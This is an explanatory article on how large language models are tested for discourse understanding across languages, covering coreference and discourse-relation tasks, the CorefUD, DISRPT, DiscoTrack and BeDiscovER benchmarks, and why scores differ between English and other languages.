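# Multilingual evaluation of discourse understanding in large language models

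## Discourse understanding and why its tests are mostly in English

Discourse is connected text or talk longer than one sentence. Discourse understanding is the ability to follow it, for example by knowing who "she" refers to three sentences after the person was mentioned, or seeing that one statement gives the reason for another. Researchers test this ability in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing a model's answers with those that human readers have marked in the same texts. Most of this marking, and most of the rules for doing it, began with English. A good score in English therefore doesn't show how well the same model follows a document in Turkish or Thai.

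### The tasks

A short invented text holds nearly everything that the tests cover:

> Anna bought an old house. The door would not open because the lock had rusted. She called a locksmith. He came within the hour. By noon Anna was inside.

"Anna", "She" and the second "Anna" refer to one woman, and "a locksmith" and "He" refer to one man. A stretch of text that refers to something is a mention, and the relation between mentions of the same thing is coreference. Coreference resolution means finding the mentions in a document and sorting them into groups, one for each person or thing. Entity tracking is the skill of following those groups as the text goes on. A Spanish version of the third sentence would normally be *Llamó a un cerrajero*, with no word for "she". This unspoken reference is a zero mention, and whoever builds a Spanish test has to decide whether to count it. *Findings of the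 Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026), a report on a yearly competition, notes that such differences complicate the task in languages other than English.

A discourse relation is the link in meaning between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or condition. In the second sentence, the connective "because" signals a cause, so the relation is explicit. No word signals that the stuck door caused Anna's phone call, so that relation is implicit and the reader has to supply a "so". Implicit relations are common, and they are harder for a machine to identify. *DiscoExplorer* (Zeldes, 2026) shows that causal relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a large English corpus, more often lack a connective than have one. Concessions ("although") and conditions ("if") mostly have one.

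After mentioning a house, a writer can use the definite article in "the door" without having introduced a door, because readers know that houses have doors. This is bridging, which Levine and Zeldes (2025) define in *GUMBridge* as a reference whose interpretation depends on something earlier that is not identical to it. The door and the house are different things, so the two expressions do not corefer.

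Salience, finally, is the relative importance of the people and things in a text. In the example, Anna is more salient than the lock. *GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) scores salience using five summaries of each document in an English corpus, giving every entity one point for each summary that mentions it. About 84.5% of entities score zero in the data used in *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026).

The table shows these notions as test questions. Most follow the question forms in *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), which tests language models in up to 12 languages.

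| Task | What the model has to do | Answer for the Anna text |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | Group all mentions by what they refer to | Anna, She, Anna; a locksmith, He |
| Coreference judgement | Say whether "a locksmith" and "He" are the same | Yes |
| Most-mentioned entity | Name the entity with the most mentions | Anna |
| Mention count | Count the mentions of Anna | 3 |
| Segmentation | Split the text into the smallest units that can enter a relation | "The door would not open" / "because the lock had rusted" |
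| Connective detection | Mark every connective | because |
| Relation classification | Pick the relation between the door's not opening and the rusted lock | Causal |
| Implicit connective prediction | Supply the missing link between sentences two and three | so |
| Bridging | Say whether "The door" depends on an earlier thing, on which, and how | Yes; an old house; part of a whole |
| Salience | Choose the more important of Anna and the lock | Anna |

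### Corpora, models and scores

An annotated corpus is a collection of texts in which people have marked features of discourse according to written guidelines. Their marks serve as the answer key. For discourse relations, the guidelines usually belong to an annotation framework, a theory with its own rules for what counts as a relation and what to call it.

Corpus builders normally set aside one part of a corpus for training and a smaller part for testing. Researchers fit a trained system's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to the training part, so the system also learns the quirks of the annotation guidelines. Its score depends partly on how much training data its language has. A prompted model gets only instructions (zero-shot) or instructions with a few solved examples (few-shot), so its score reflects both comprehension and luck in matching any annotation conventions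 the prompt leaves out. In DISRPT 2025, a research competition on discourse relations in many languages, one team tried both methods and got worse results from its prompted models, according to Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025) in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*.

When every question has one right answer, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. The baseline from random guessing depends on the task. It is about 50% for balanced yes/no questions and about 6% when there are 17 relation labels to choose from.

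Accuracy suits tasks badly when the model has to find things. Suppose a text contains 10 connectives, and a model marks 8 words, of which 6 really are connectives. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 6/8 or 75%. Its recall, the share of the true connectives that it found, is 6/10 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

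The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a model gains little by marking every word or only the most certain one. Systems that behave very differently can still get the same F1. On a Turkish corpus in DISRPT 2025, one system had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 52.2%, which also gives an F1 of about 67%. It was nearly always right when it marked a connective, but it missed almost half of the connectives in the corpus. Coreference resolution has its own variants of F1 because its answer is a set of groups, not a list of words.

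### How the tests came to be English

Braud and colleagues point out that the two corpora used most in research on discourse relations both consist of English *Wall Street Journal* articles from the same period. The older one, *RST Discourse Treebank* (Carlson, Marcu and Okurowski, 2002), contains 385 articles, 347 for training and 38 for testing. It follows Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which represents a whole text as a tree. The leaves are elementary discourse units, the smallest units in the table's segmentation task. Higher nodes join neighbouring stretches of text, name the relation between them, and show which stretch carries the essential information.

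In the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), annotators labelled the relations marked by connectives and those between adjacent sentences, without building such a tree. Version 2 held over 40,600 relations, and Prasad, Webber and colleagues (2019) added another 13,000 in *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0*. Researchers followed this approach to build similar corpora in other languages, some of which use categories that annotators first worked out on American financial news. Both projects probably chose the newspaper more for convenience than because of any view about English, since they drew their articles from the Penn Treebank, an earlier corpus that already had grammatical analyses.

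Coreference evaluation has been less dominated by English. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013), the last of several releases, contains 2.9 million words, of which about 1.7 million are English, 0.9 million Chinese and 0.3 million Arabic. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) was a competition on all three languages. Even so, OntoNotes narrowed the field. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, calls it the long-standing "de facto standard". According to *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026), researchers for years built and tuned their systems solely on restricted datasets of this kind, mostly news, broadcast conversation and web text.

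Tests of bridging and salience are the most limited to English. Levine and Zeldes, in *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora* (2025), describe the core English bridging corpora as *Wall Street Journal* news more than 30 years old. Their own GUMBridge covers 24 genres, but only in English. Bu and colleagues found almost no work on salience in other languages. As a result, all five bridging and salience tasks in DiscoTrack, out of 11 tasks in total, exist only in English.

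Recent surveys show that language tests in general are similarly skewed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, collected 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and deliberately excluded English-only benchmarks. English was still the most frequent language, with nearly 1,000 appearances. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. These cover 219 languages, 36% of which appear in only one dataset. The ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 task categories, while the 160 poorest-resourced typically have tests in one to three.

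The two surveys' figures on translation seem to conflict because they count different units. Wu and colleagues classify 61.4% of benchmarks as untranslated, whereas Uppadhyay and colleagues find that 56% of their dataset–language pairs were translated from English. An English test translated into 30 languages is one benchmark in the first survey and 30 pairs in the second. Neither survey includes English-only tests, so both understate the share of English in evaluation as a whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) does include them in its count of 56 medical benchmarks. English appears in 45 of these, Chinese in 17, and languages such as Arabic, Russian and Hindi in two to six each.

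*Disco-Bench* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at a discourse benchmark in more than one language. It has nine tasks in Chinese, English or both, built largely from literary texts. Three test understanding: finding the speaker of a line in a novel, restoring pronouns that Chinese leaves out, and answering school reading-comprehension questions. Three more concern translation, and the last three have the model fill in or continue a text. A separate set of 1,294 examples pairs an original passage with a version whose discourse links the researchers had disrupted, to test which one a model prefers. English usually has more coverage than other languages, but here all three understanding tasks are in Chinese only, so researchers cannot use them to compare a model's understanding in the two languages. Bu and colleagues say that translation and text completion benefit from discourse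 understanding but do not test it directly.

Newer collections, such as CorefUD for coreference and DISRPT for discourse relations, cover many more languages, but 14 of the 38 relation datasets in DISRPT 2025 are in English.

### The English gap and its possible sources

The English gap is a model's English score minus its score in another language on the same task. A model that scores 60% in English and 52% in Polish has a gap of 8 percentage points; if the scores are reversed, the gap is −8. A gap can result from differences in the model's ability, the difficulty of the texts, the annotation rules, or the prompt or scoring.

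A model may really understand less in the other language, most obviously because it was trained on little text in that language. Braud and colleagues suspect this explains why relation classifiers scored low on Nigerian Pidgin, since the underlying models had probably been trained on almost no documents in it. They also report weak results on an English corpus, but there they suspect the cause is the texts, in which annotators linked very long passages, some of several sentences.

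Test texts in other languages can also be easier than the English ones. English corpora often mix speech with writing and cover many genres, while the Czech, Spanish and Russian coreference data in DiscoTrack are standard written prose. Bu and colleagues suggest this may be why models sometimes score higher outside English, but they note that the explanation does not fit Turkish, where the texts are all written and the scores are lower.

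Differences in annotation rules can create a score gap even within one language. Porada compared English corpora and found that they define coreference differently. In "he is the teacher", the PreCo corpus treats "he" and "the teacher" as coreferring, but OntoNotes does not. PreCo also links two general uses of "trees", which OntoNotes usually leaves unlinked, and a strong system trained on OntoNotes missed that link. OntoNotes also doesn't mark things mentioned only once, like the lock in the Anna text. Systems trained on it usually fail to find such mentions in corpora that do mark them, according to *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations* (2025). If two such corpora were in different languages, the mismatch would look like a language gap. Bu and colleagues' human annotators also fell short of perfect scores on every English task, partly because even counting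 mentions depends on how a dataset defines a mention.

The clearest case of a gap between languages caused by scoring comes from mathematics. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a test of 250 school problems in English and ten other languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. The scoring program was written for English number formats and misread French ones. Fixing this raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting badly translated or ambiguous questions added 8.4 more. The same corrections raised the English score by 2 points, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

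### Two readings of the evidence

Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that gains on English benchmarks can obscure systematic failures in other languages. Developers can correct only the failures they see, and many languages have few tests that could reveal them. The concern is stronger for discourse. English rarely drops pronouns, so an English test shows almost nothing about whether a model can recover the missing "she" in Spanish or Chinese.

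The rival view is that the measured gaps come mostly from differences between datasets. The French example supports this view. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) also support it in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, where they found that translation errors are associated with lower accuracy even after accounting for mistakes in the English originals. But neither result concerns discourse. The mathematics study also leaves open the possibility of real deficits, because GPT OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, still scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili after all the corrections.

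Both views can be right, because English-only testing can hide a weakness and a careless comparison between languages can overstate or understate it. For example, easy Czech texts could offset a model's poorer grasp of Czech, so that its scores show no gap. If researchers hold the content, rules and scoring constant across languages, a gap caused by ability should remain, while one caused by mismatched corpora should shrink.

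## How annotated corpora become a multilingual benchmark

Annotating discourse from scratch in a dozen languages would take years, so the builders of multilingual tests mostly reuse existing corpora. Research groups first gather corpora from many projects and convert them to one file format, as they did for CorefUD and DISRPT. Other researchers then turn the converted annotations into questions for language models, as Bu and colleagues did in DiscoTrack. Conversion standardizes the format but leaves most of the original texts and annotation rules unchanged. Many of the mismatches that can distort the gap between a model's scores in English and in other languages are therefore already present in the source corpora.

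### CorefUD: one format for coreference

CorefUD 1.4 has 29 public datasets in 19 languages, with about 7.7 million words in total. Three Czech corpora supply about 35% of the words, while four English ones supply about 10%.

Every corpus in the collection comes in CoNLL-U, a text format with one word per line and a grammatical tree for each sentence. The trees follow Universal Dependencies, a scheme for describing grammar the same way across languages. Nearly every word in a tree depends on another word. In the mention "an old house", both "an" and "old" depend on "house", so "house" is the head.

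Heads help with scoring because projects disagree about where a mention ends. One might mark "an old house" and another "an old house with a rusted lock". A scorer that compares heads can match the two, since both have the head "house". But the heads depend on the syntactic trees, and four of the five corpora new to version 1.4 had no Universal Dependencies trees of their own. The organisers generated trees for them with an automatic parser, UDPipe 2, and parsing errors may produce wrong heads.

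A file with one line per word has no line for a zero mention, such as the unspoken "she" in *Llamó a un cerrajero*. CorefUD therefore adds an empty node, an extra line that stands for the missing pronoun and is attached to the verb *llamó*. The empty node can then belong to the same group as "Anna".

Only 12 of the 29 datasets contain empty nodes, and the language doesn't always explain why the others lack them. Korean and Hindi speakers regularly leave out pronouns, but the Korean and Hindi corpora have no empty nodes to mark them, so a system's handling of unspoken subjects doesn't affect its score there. The Turkish corpus has about 209 empty nodes per 1,000 words, so handling them well matters a great deal to a system's Turkish score.

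The annotation rules remain only partly harmonised. According to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, the converters try to extract coreference and otherwise preserve the original annotation. Only some projects marked references to events, such as "this" in "The lock had rusted, and this annoyed Anna". The annotators of LitBank, a corpus of English fiction, distinguished only six types of entity. The annotators of FantasyCoref, a corpus of English fantasy stories, wrote special rules for characters who change form, so that a frog and the prince it turns into can count as one entity.

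The table compares ten of the corpora. The averages are calculated from the organisers' published totals, and the mention counts exclude anything mentioned only once.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Documents | Words per document | Mentions per 1,000 words | Empty nodes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English GUM | Mixed speech and writing | 237 | 987 | 175 | 0.5 |
| English LitBank | Fiction | 100 | 2,105 | 111 | 0 |
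| French LitBankFr | Fiction | 29 | 9,551 | 124 | 0 |
| Dutch OpenBoek | Fiction | 9 | 11,502 | 164 | 0 |
| German PotsdamCC | Newspaper commentary | 176 | 189 | 76 | 0 |
| Spanish AnCora | News | 1,356 | 338 | 154 | 18 |
| Czech PDT | News | 3,165 | 264 | 185 | 25 |
| Czech PDTSC | Conversation | 1,553 | 479 | 249 | 84 |
| Turkish ITCC | Writing | 24 | 2,307 | 390 | 209 |
| Latin CorefLat | Prose and plays | 16 | 1,623 | 80 | 0 |

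The average document in the Dutch corpus is about 60 times as long as the average document in the German one. In the Dutch corpus, 5% of entities have first and last mentions more than 8,708 words apart, whereas the corresponding distance in the German corpus is 165 words. Tracking a character through a novel is probably harder than tracking a politician through a short commentary, whatever the language.

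Document length can also mislead, because coreference may be marked only over short stretches of a long text. In the Czech conversation corpus, each conversation is cut into pieces of 50 sentences, and coreference is marked only within a piece. For the Ancient Greek and Old Church Slavonic corpora, annotators worked with a window of 13 sentences. A person who is mentioned again after a gap of 30 sentences may therefore count as someone new.

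The density of mentions varies just as much. Turkish has about five times as many mentions per 1,000 words as German. Zero mentions explain part of this difference, but annotation rules also matter, since the density ranges from 77 to 175 among the English corpora alone. LitBank has fewer mentions than GUM at least partly because its annotators ignored many kinds of entities.

For the 2026 competition, the organisers dropped two datasets, a very small English one and its German counterpart, because their unstable scores had too much influence on the overall average. They also limited most test sets to 25,000 words by drawing whole documents at random. They kept the full test sets for the two longest literary collections, since a limit would have left only a few books. Conversion can also introduce errors, and one such error removed some links in the Latin corpus.

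Language models need a simpler format than CoNLL-U, so the organisers also provide each document as a single line of text. Square brackets and an identifier mark each mention, and an empty node appears as a marked extra word directly after the verb it depends on. This format loses some information. For example, when a verb has both an unspoken subject and an unspoken object, the format doesn't show which empty node is the subject and which is the object. Language models also make copying errors, such as omitting a closing bracket or changing a word. A cleaning program repairs the brackets and aligns the output with the original text before scoring.

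### DISRPT: six frameworks and 17 labels

Discourse relations are harder to combine because the projects differ in what they count as a relation and where they mark one. The 39 datasets in DISRPT 2025 cover 16 languages and follow six annotation frameworks. RST and PDTB account for 29 of the datasets. Enhanced RST adds links to the RST tree and records the words that signal a relation. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) represents a text or conversation as a graph in which one statement can link to several others. Discourse dependency corpora link pairs of small units directly, without combining them into larger ones. The sixth framework is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

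Braud and colleagues define a dataset as a combination of language, framework and corpus, so the same texts can belong to more than one dataset. The texts of GUM, for example, form one dataset with Enhanced RST annotations and another with PDTB annotations. A collection of TED talks counts as three datasets because it has English, Portuguese and Turkish versions.

Only English, Chinese, German and Portuguese have data in more than one framework. French has only SDRT data, and Polish has only ISO data. Italian, Thai, Turkish and Nigerian Pidgin have only PDTB data, and the other six languages have only RST data. If a system scores higher in Polish than in French, the difference may come from the frameworks rather than the languages.

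DISRPT's common format uses separate files for different tasks. For segmentation and connective detection, each word has its own line, with the answer in the last column. One version of the file also shows where sentences begin and gives their grammar, while another has only the words and the document boundaries. For relation classification, each line holds a pair of text units. The pair "The door would not open" and "because the lock had rusted" would come with the full sentence, the direction of the relation, the label from the original corpus and the DISRPT label. In a PDTB corpus, the original label would be "contingency.cause.reason" and the DISRPT label would be CAUSE.

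The 2023 edition's data contained 306 relation labels. The frameworks shared almost none of them, so a model could learn little about Russian relations from Portuguese examples. Five discourse experts sorted all 306 into 17 classes, drawing partly on the ISO standard and on a separate set of 17 labels by Florian Eichin and colleagues. They then checked that the labels of the newly added corpora also fitted these classes. The 17 classes are alternation, attribution, cause, comment, concession, condition, conjunction, contrast, elaboration, explanation, frame, mode, organization, purpose, query, reformulation and temporal.

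Some distinctions disappeared on the way.

| DISRPT label | Examples of what it combines | What a test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Synchronous, asynchronous | Whether a model knows that two events overlapped or came one after the other |
| Condition | Condition, negative condition | Whether it distinguishes "if" from "unless" |
| Contrast | Contrast, exception, correction | Whether it can tell a difference between two things from a correction |
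| Mode | Manner, similarity | Whether it separates how something happens from what it resembles |
| Query | Question and answer, acknowledgement, problem and solution | Whether it recognises what kind of exchange takes place |

The shared labels are often only as specific as those in the least detailed corpora. Six corpora have only a general label for time, so keeping a finer distinction would have meant annotating their temporal relations again. Braud and colleagues admit that the result is "not completely satisfying", but they consider the loss of detail necessary for comparing frameworks. The files still record the direction of each relation in another column, so a researcher can tell whether the first unit gives the cause or the result.

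The mapping separates cause from explanation less reliably. "The door would not open because the lock had rusted" describes a cause in the world, while "Anna must be home, because the lights are on" is an explanation, giving a reason for believing something. The published examples of the mapping list the ISO label "cause" and the PDTB label "contingency.cause" under both categories. Where the original annotators used one label for both ideas, the DISRPT label may not reliably distinguish them. GPT-5 often confused the two in DiscoTrack, and some of these errors may come from the labels.

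Individual datasets contain between 9 and 17 of the labels, because the projects chose to annotate different things. In "Anna said the lock was old", RST annotators mark an attribution that links the statement to its source, but PDTB annotators don't treat this as a discourse relation. All eight datasets with the full set of 17 labels follow RST or Enhanced RST, while the Chinese Discourse Treebank, a PDTB corpus, has only nine. The labels also depend on the type of text, since questions and acknowledgements are common in conversations and rare in news.

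The number of labels a corpus uses affects how hard the task is. Random guessing gives about 11% accuracy with nine equally likely labels and about 6% with 17. A trained system can learn which labels never occur in a particular corpus, but a prompted model that has all 17 to choose from may pick one that the annotators never used.

The English PDTB raised a different problem because it shares many articles with the RST Discourse Treebank, and the builders of the two corpora had split those articles differently into training and test sets. Braud and colleagues required each team to build a single model for all the datasets in a task, so a model could have trained on an article from one corpus and then been tested on the same article in the other.

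The organisers therefore gave the PDTB the same division as the RST Discourse Treebank. They also added sections 21 and 22, which earlier researchers had used for testing, to the PDTB test set, increasing it from 91 to 180 files. Among other changes to the corpora, they removed the science section of the Russian corpus after one of the corpus's authors reported faulty annotations there. These changes improved the benchmark but make results from 2025 harder to compare with earlier ones.

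English supplies 28,116 of the 43,716 test relations in DISRPT, or 64%. Czech has 148, fewer than any other language, so one answer changes the Czech score by about 0.7 points. Six datasets have no training set, which lets researchers test how trained systems perform on unfamiliar kinds of text. Four are in English, and the other two are the Portuguese and Turkish TED talks.

### DiscoTrack's questions about entities

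CorefUD and DISRPT were built for trained systems, which can return thousands of labels in a fixed format. Bu and colleagues considered full coreference resolution an unnatural task for a language model and turned the CorefUD annotations into three kinds of question. A short invented document shows how they work:

> The architect Rui Sá showed the mayor his plans for a library. She liked them, but the library had no lift. Sá said he would add one. The mayor thanked him.

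An annotator would probably sort the repeated mentions like this:

| Entity | Mentions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The architect | The architect Rui Sá, his, Sá, he, him | 5 |
| The mayor | the mayor, She, The mayor | 3 |
| The plans | his plans for a library, them | 2 |
| The library | a library, the library | 2 |

The first task, ENTMAX, is to identify the entity the text mentions most often. The answer is the architect, and the model must name him with a mention that isn't a pronoun, forms a complete phrase and can't refer to anyone else in the document. "The architect Rui Sá" and "Sá" both qualify. "He" is wrong because it is a pronoun, and "Rui Sá" is wrong because the annotator marked no mention with exactly those words. Similarly, Bu and colleagues explain that "Obama" is a wrong answer if the text contains "President Obama" but never "Obama" alone. If all the mentions of an entity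 are pronouns, such as the "I" and "me" of a long monologue, they accept any of them.

In ENTCOUNT, the model must count how many times the text mentions a given entity. The correct answer for "Sá" is 5, although the name appears only twice. Bu and colleagues balanced the questions so that entities with few and many mentions, from 1 to 20, appear equally often.

A model could easily misunderstand both tasks. Bu and colleagues write that their prompts explain the rules for acceptable answers, but the ENTMAX prompt in their appendix contains only the question, the document and an instruction to ignore speaker labels. The ENTCOUNT prompt is just as short and doesn't mention pronouns. A model that answers "2" for Sá may have understood the text but counted only uses of the name. Solved examples in a few-shot prompt could make the rule clearer.

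Zero mentions complicate the count further. In Spanish, the third sentence would be *Sá dijo que añadiría uno*, with no word for "he". If the answer key includes empty nodes, the answer is still 5, but a model given the ordinary Spanish text has only four mentions to count. Bu and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. The choice matters most for Turkish, Czech, Polish and Spanish, the four languages in these tasks whose corpora contain many empty nodes.

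In the third task, ENTCOREF, the question is whether two marked mentions in the document refer to the same entity. Questions with the answer "yes" are easy to make, for example from "The architect Rui Sá" and "him". For questions with the answer "no", a random pair such as "a library" and "him" would be too obvious, so Bu and colleagues used a trained coreference system, MSCAW-coref, to find more confusing pairs.

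For each pronoun or other later mention, the system estimates the probability that each earlier mention refers to the same person or thing. For "him", it might give "Sá" a probability of 70% and "the mayor" 20%. Bu and colleagues discard the correct earlier mention and take the most probable wrong one, here "the mayor". They also check that human annotators marked both mentions in the original corpus. Otherwise a model might reject a pair because one phrase was cut off in the wrong place.

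This makes the English questions harder, but the effect may differ between languages. Where the system performs well, its most probable wrong answer is likely to be tempting, but where it performs poorly, its wrong answers may be odd enough for a language model to reject easily. The questions also concentrate on MSCAW-coref's likely errors, which may not be the ones a human reader would make.

The proportion of "yes" and "no" answers may also differ between languages. Aya-Expanse 8B, one of the smaller models in the study, scored exactly 50% in English, Czech, Polish and Russian when given solved examples, but 93.8% in French. Most likely, it gave the same answer almost every time, and that answer is much more common in the French set. If so, a high French score is very weak evidence that a model can resolve coreference.

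### DiscoTrack's questions about relations

The other three multilingual tasks draw on DISRPT and some additional corpora in the PDTB framework. In RELCLF, the model reads two stretches of text and identifies the relation between them. For "She liked them" and "but the library had no lift", the answer could be concession or contrast, depending on the annotator's rules. The prompt defines each of the 17 labels in a sentence and tells the model to ignore the direction of the relation. Bu and colleagues left out pairs that annotators had given more than one label.

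RELEXP tests connective detection. The model receives a sentence and a list of possible connectives in that language, taken from the DISRPT training data. It must return the sentence with curly brackets around each connective, as in "She liked them, {but} the library had no lift." The list helps but isn't enough, because a word like "and" is a connective when it joins two statements but usually not when it joins two nouns. Some sentences contain no connective, and for these the model must reply "no explicit connective".

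In RELIMP, a model has to supply a connective that the writer left out. Between "Sá said he would add one" and "The mayor thanked him", a reader might supply "so". Bu and colleagues take the answers from corpora whose annotators wrote down a suitable connective for each implicit relation, and they add pairs for which no connective is suitable. The task is partly subjective, since "so" and "therefore" would both make sense in this example.

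Each task needs a particular kind of annotation, so the languages differ by task. The table gives the number of questions.

| Language | ENTMAX | ENTCOUNT | ENTCOREF | RELCLF | RELEXP | RELIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 234 | 405 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| German | 221 | 173 | 104 | 500 | 322 | 301 |
| Polish | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 326 |
| Turkish | 22 | 376 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 342 |
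| Czech | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | – |
| Russian | 179 | 373 | 500 | 500 | – | 296 |
| French | 143 | 413 | 500 | 500 | – | – |
| Spanish | 500 | 472 | 500 | 500 | – | – |
| Chinese | – | – | – | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Portuguese | – | – | – | 500 | 500 | 316 |
| Italian | – | – | – | 500 | 262 | – |
| Thai | – | – | – | 500 | 500 | – |

Only RELCLF covers all 12 languages, and only English, German, Polish and Turkish have all six tasks. A "non-English average" therefore covers different languages depending on the task. It includes Chinese for RELIMP but not for ENTMAX, where Czech, Polish and Spanish supply most of the questions. Turkish has only 22 ENTMAX questions, probably because its corpus contains only 24 documents. A single answer changes the Turkish ENTMAX score by 4.5 points.

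The five English-only tasks test salience and bridging. SALTOP asks for the three most salient entities in a document, and SALREL asks which of two is more salient. To keep SALREL from being too easy, Bu and colleagues left out entities that none of the document's five summaries mentioned. One of the three bridging tasks has 11 types of link to choose from. Extending these tasks to another language would take a lot of work. For salience, someone would have to obtain five summaries of every document and match the people and things in them to the annotated mentions.

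Language models may have seen published corpora and their annotations during training, which is a possible problem in any of these tasks. Bu and colleagues consider this unlikely to have affected their results much, because several of their sources were new and the models' scores were modest. That is reasonable for the newest English data, but some of the other corpora have been public for years. Even so, a model that had seen them would still need to convert the annotations into answers to new questions.

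### BeDiscovER's sample of DISRPT

*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) combines 52 existing datasets into a broader benchmark with five parts: the meanings of "just" and "otherwise", the order of events, discourse relations, putting shuffled sentences in order, and the structure of conversations. Only the discourse relations part, which comes from DISRPT 2025, covers the 16 languages it reports; the other four parts are in English.

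Li and Carenini used 8,757 of the 43,716 DISRPT test relations, about a fifth, because running every model on the whole set would have been too expensive or slow. They left out DISRPT's other two tasks because they regarded segmentation as nearly solved, with F1 scores around 90%, and connective detection as easier than classifying relations.

BeDiscovER and DiscoTrack's RELCLF share much of their source data and the same 17 labels, but their prompts give the model different information. In BeDiscovER, Li and Carenini name the language, corpus and annotation framework and state the direction of the relation, but they list the labels without defining them. In DiscoTrack, Bu and colleagues define the labels but leave out the corpus and framework. The first prompt might help a model that knows the habits of RST annotators, while a model that doesn't would probably do better with the second.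 Both benchmarks give their instructions in English whatever the language of the text.

Li and Carenini also collected figures on how well the original annotators agreed. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0.56 for the Basque corpus, 0.57 for the French and 0.84 for the Thai. English has some of the highest and lowest values, from above 0.9 for two sets of mixed texts to 0.31 for speeches at the UN Security Council. Li and Carenini found no figures for Persian, Italian or Polish. These values are for the original projects' labels. Agreement on the 17 combined labels may be higher, since merging two labels removes any disagreement between them.

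### Licences and missing languages

Licences limit which corpora researchers can include in an open benchmark. Bu and colleagues could therefore use only some of those in CorefUD and DISRPT, and they warn that results on the others might differ. Licences also affected the 2025 DISRPT competition, where one team developed its relation classifier on the freely available datasets alone and the organisers had to retrain it on the full collection.

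DiscoTrack has entity tasks in eight of CorefUD's 19 languages, leaving out Korean, Hindi, Hungarian and Dutch, among others. Its relation tasks omit four of the 16 languages in DISRPT: Basque, Dutch, Persian and Nigerian Pidgin. These omissions remove several languages in which models might be expected to struggle, and Bu and colleagues don't give a reason for each one.

CorefUD and DISRPT together cover 26 languages. Four of them (Latin, Ancient Greek, Ancient Hebrew and Old Church Slavonic) are no longer everyday languages, and most of the others are European. Arabic, Bengali, Japanese, Indonesian, Urdu, Vietnamese and Swahili are missing, although each has at least tens of millions of speakers. A lack of corpora can't fully explain the absence of Arabic, because OntoNotes includes it. However, OntoNotes isn't part of the public CorefUD release, and the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes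 it under a separate licence.

Hindi is the only South Asian language in either collection, and it has coreference data but no discourse relations. Thai and Nigerian Pidgin, the only languages from Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa respectively, have discourse relations but no coreference data. Neither collection includes an indigenous language of the Americas. DiscoTrack includes Thai but not Hindi or Nigerian Pidgin, so its results don't measure how well a model follows a text in any language native to South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

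## Prompted models: scores in English and in other languages

Researchers have tested language models on DiscoTrack and BeDiscovER by prompting alone. On average, the strongest models score only slightly higher in English than in other languages, and on some tasks they score lower in English. Scores in individual languages differ from the English scores much more, some higher and some lower. Many of the largest differences probably come from the questions, the scoring or errors in the published tables, and have little to do with how well a model reads the language.

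### DiscoTrack's average scores

Bu and colleagues tested five models. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini are commercial models from OpenAI, while Aya-Expanse 8B, Qwen-1.5-7B and mT0-XL are smaller models that anyone can download. Each model did the tasks zero-shot and then few-shot, with solved examples from the same datasets. The instructions were always in English, which may itself have affected the scores. Bu and colleagues used simple prompts without instructions to reason step by step or to count mentions one sentence at a time, and they suspect that better prompts would have raised the scores.

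The smaller models often scored close to zero, probably because they didn't answer in the required format. On connective detection without examples, Aya-Expanse scored 0 in English and in most other languages. A model that scores 0 in two languages isn't necessarily equally able in both, so only the two OpenAI models' scores are useful for comparing languages.

Each cell in the table below gives the English score and then the unweighted average of the scores in the other languages, both in percent. These averages come from the per-language scores because a few of the published averages don't match them.

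| Task | GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | GPT-4o mini, few-shot | GPT-5, zero-shot | GPT-5, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-mentioned entity (ENTMAX) | 31.6 / 39.7 | 35.0 / 42.4 | 37.2 / 42.2 | 32.9 / 36.4 |
| Mention count (ENTCOUNT) | 10.4 / 8.5 | 11.6 / 7.6 | 10.4 / 7.8 | 11.4 / 7.6 |
| Coreference judgement (ENTCOREF) | 76.0 / 68.8 | 81.6 / 71.7 | 72.0 / 59.1 | 75.4 / 72.9 |
| Relation classification (RELCLF) | 33.4 / 24.9 | 41.4 / 24.7 | 45.8 / 48.4 | 40.2 / 38.2 |
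| Connective detection (RELEXP) | 47.2 / 39.6 | 52.7 / 43.8 | 47.0 / 38.7 | 47.2 / 42.4 |
| Implicit connective (RELIMP) | 21.0 / 12.8 | 24.4 / 18.7 | 21.2 / 10.2 | 24.4 / 23.2 |

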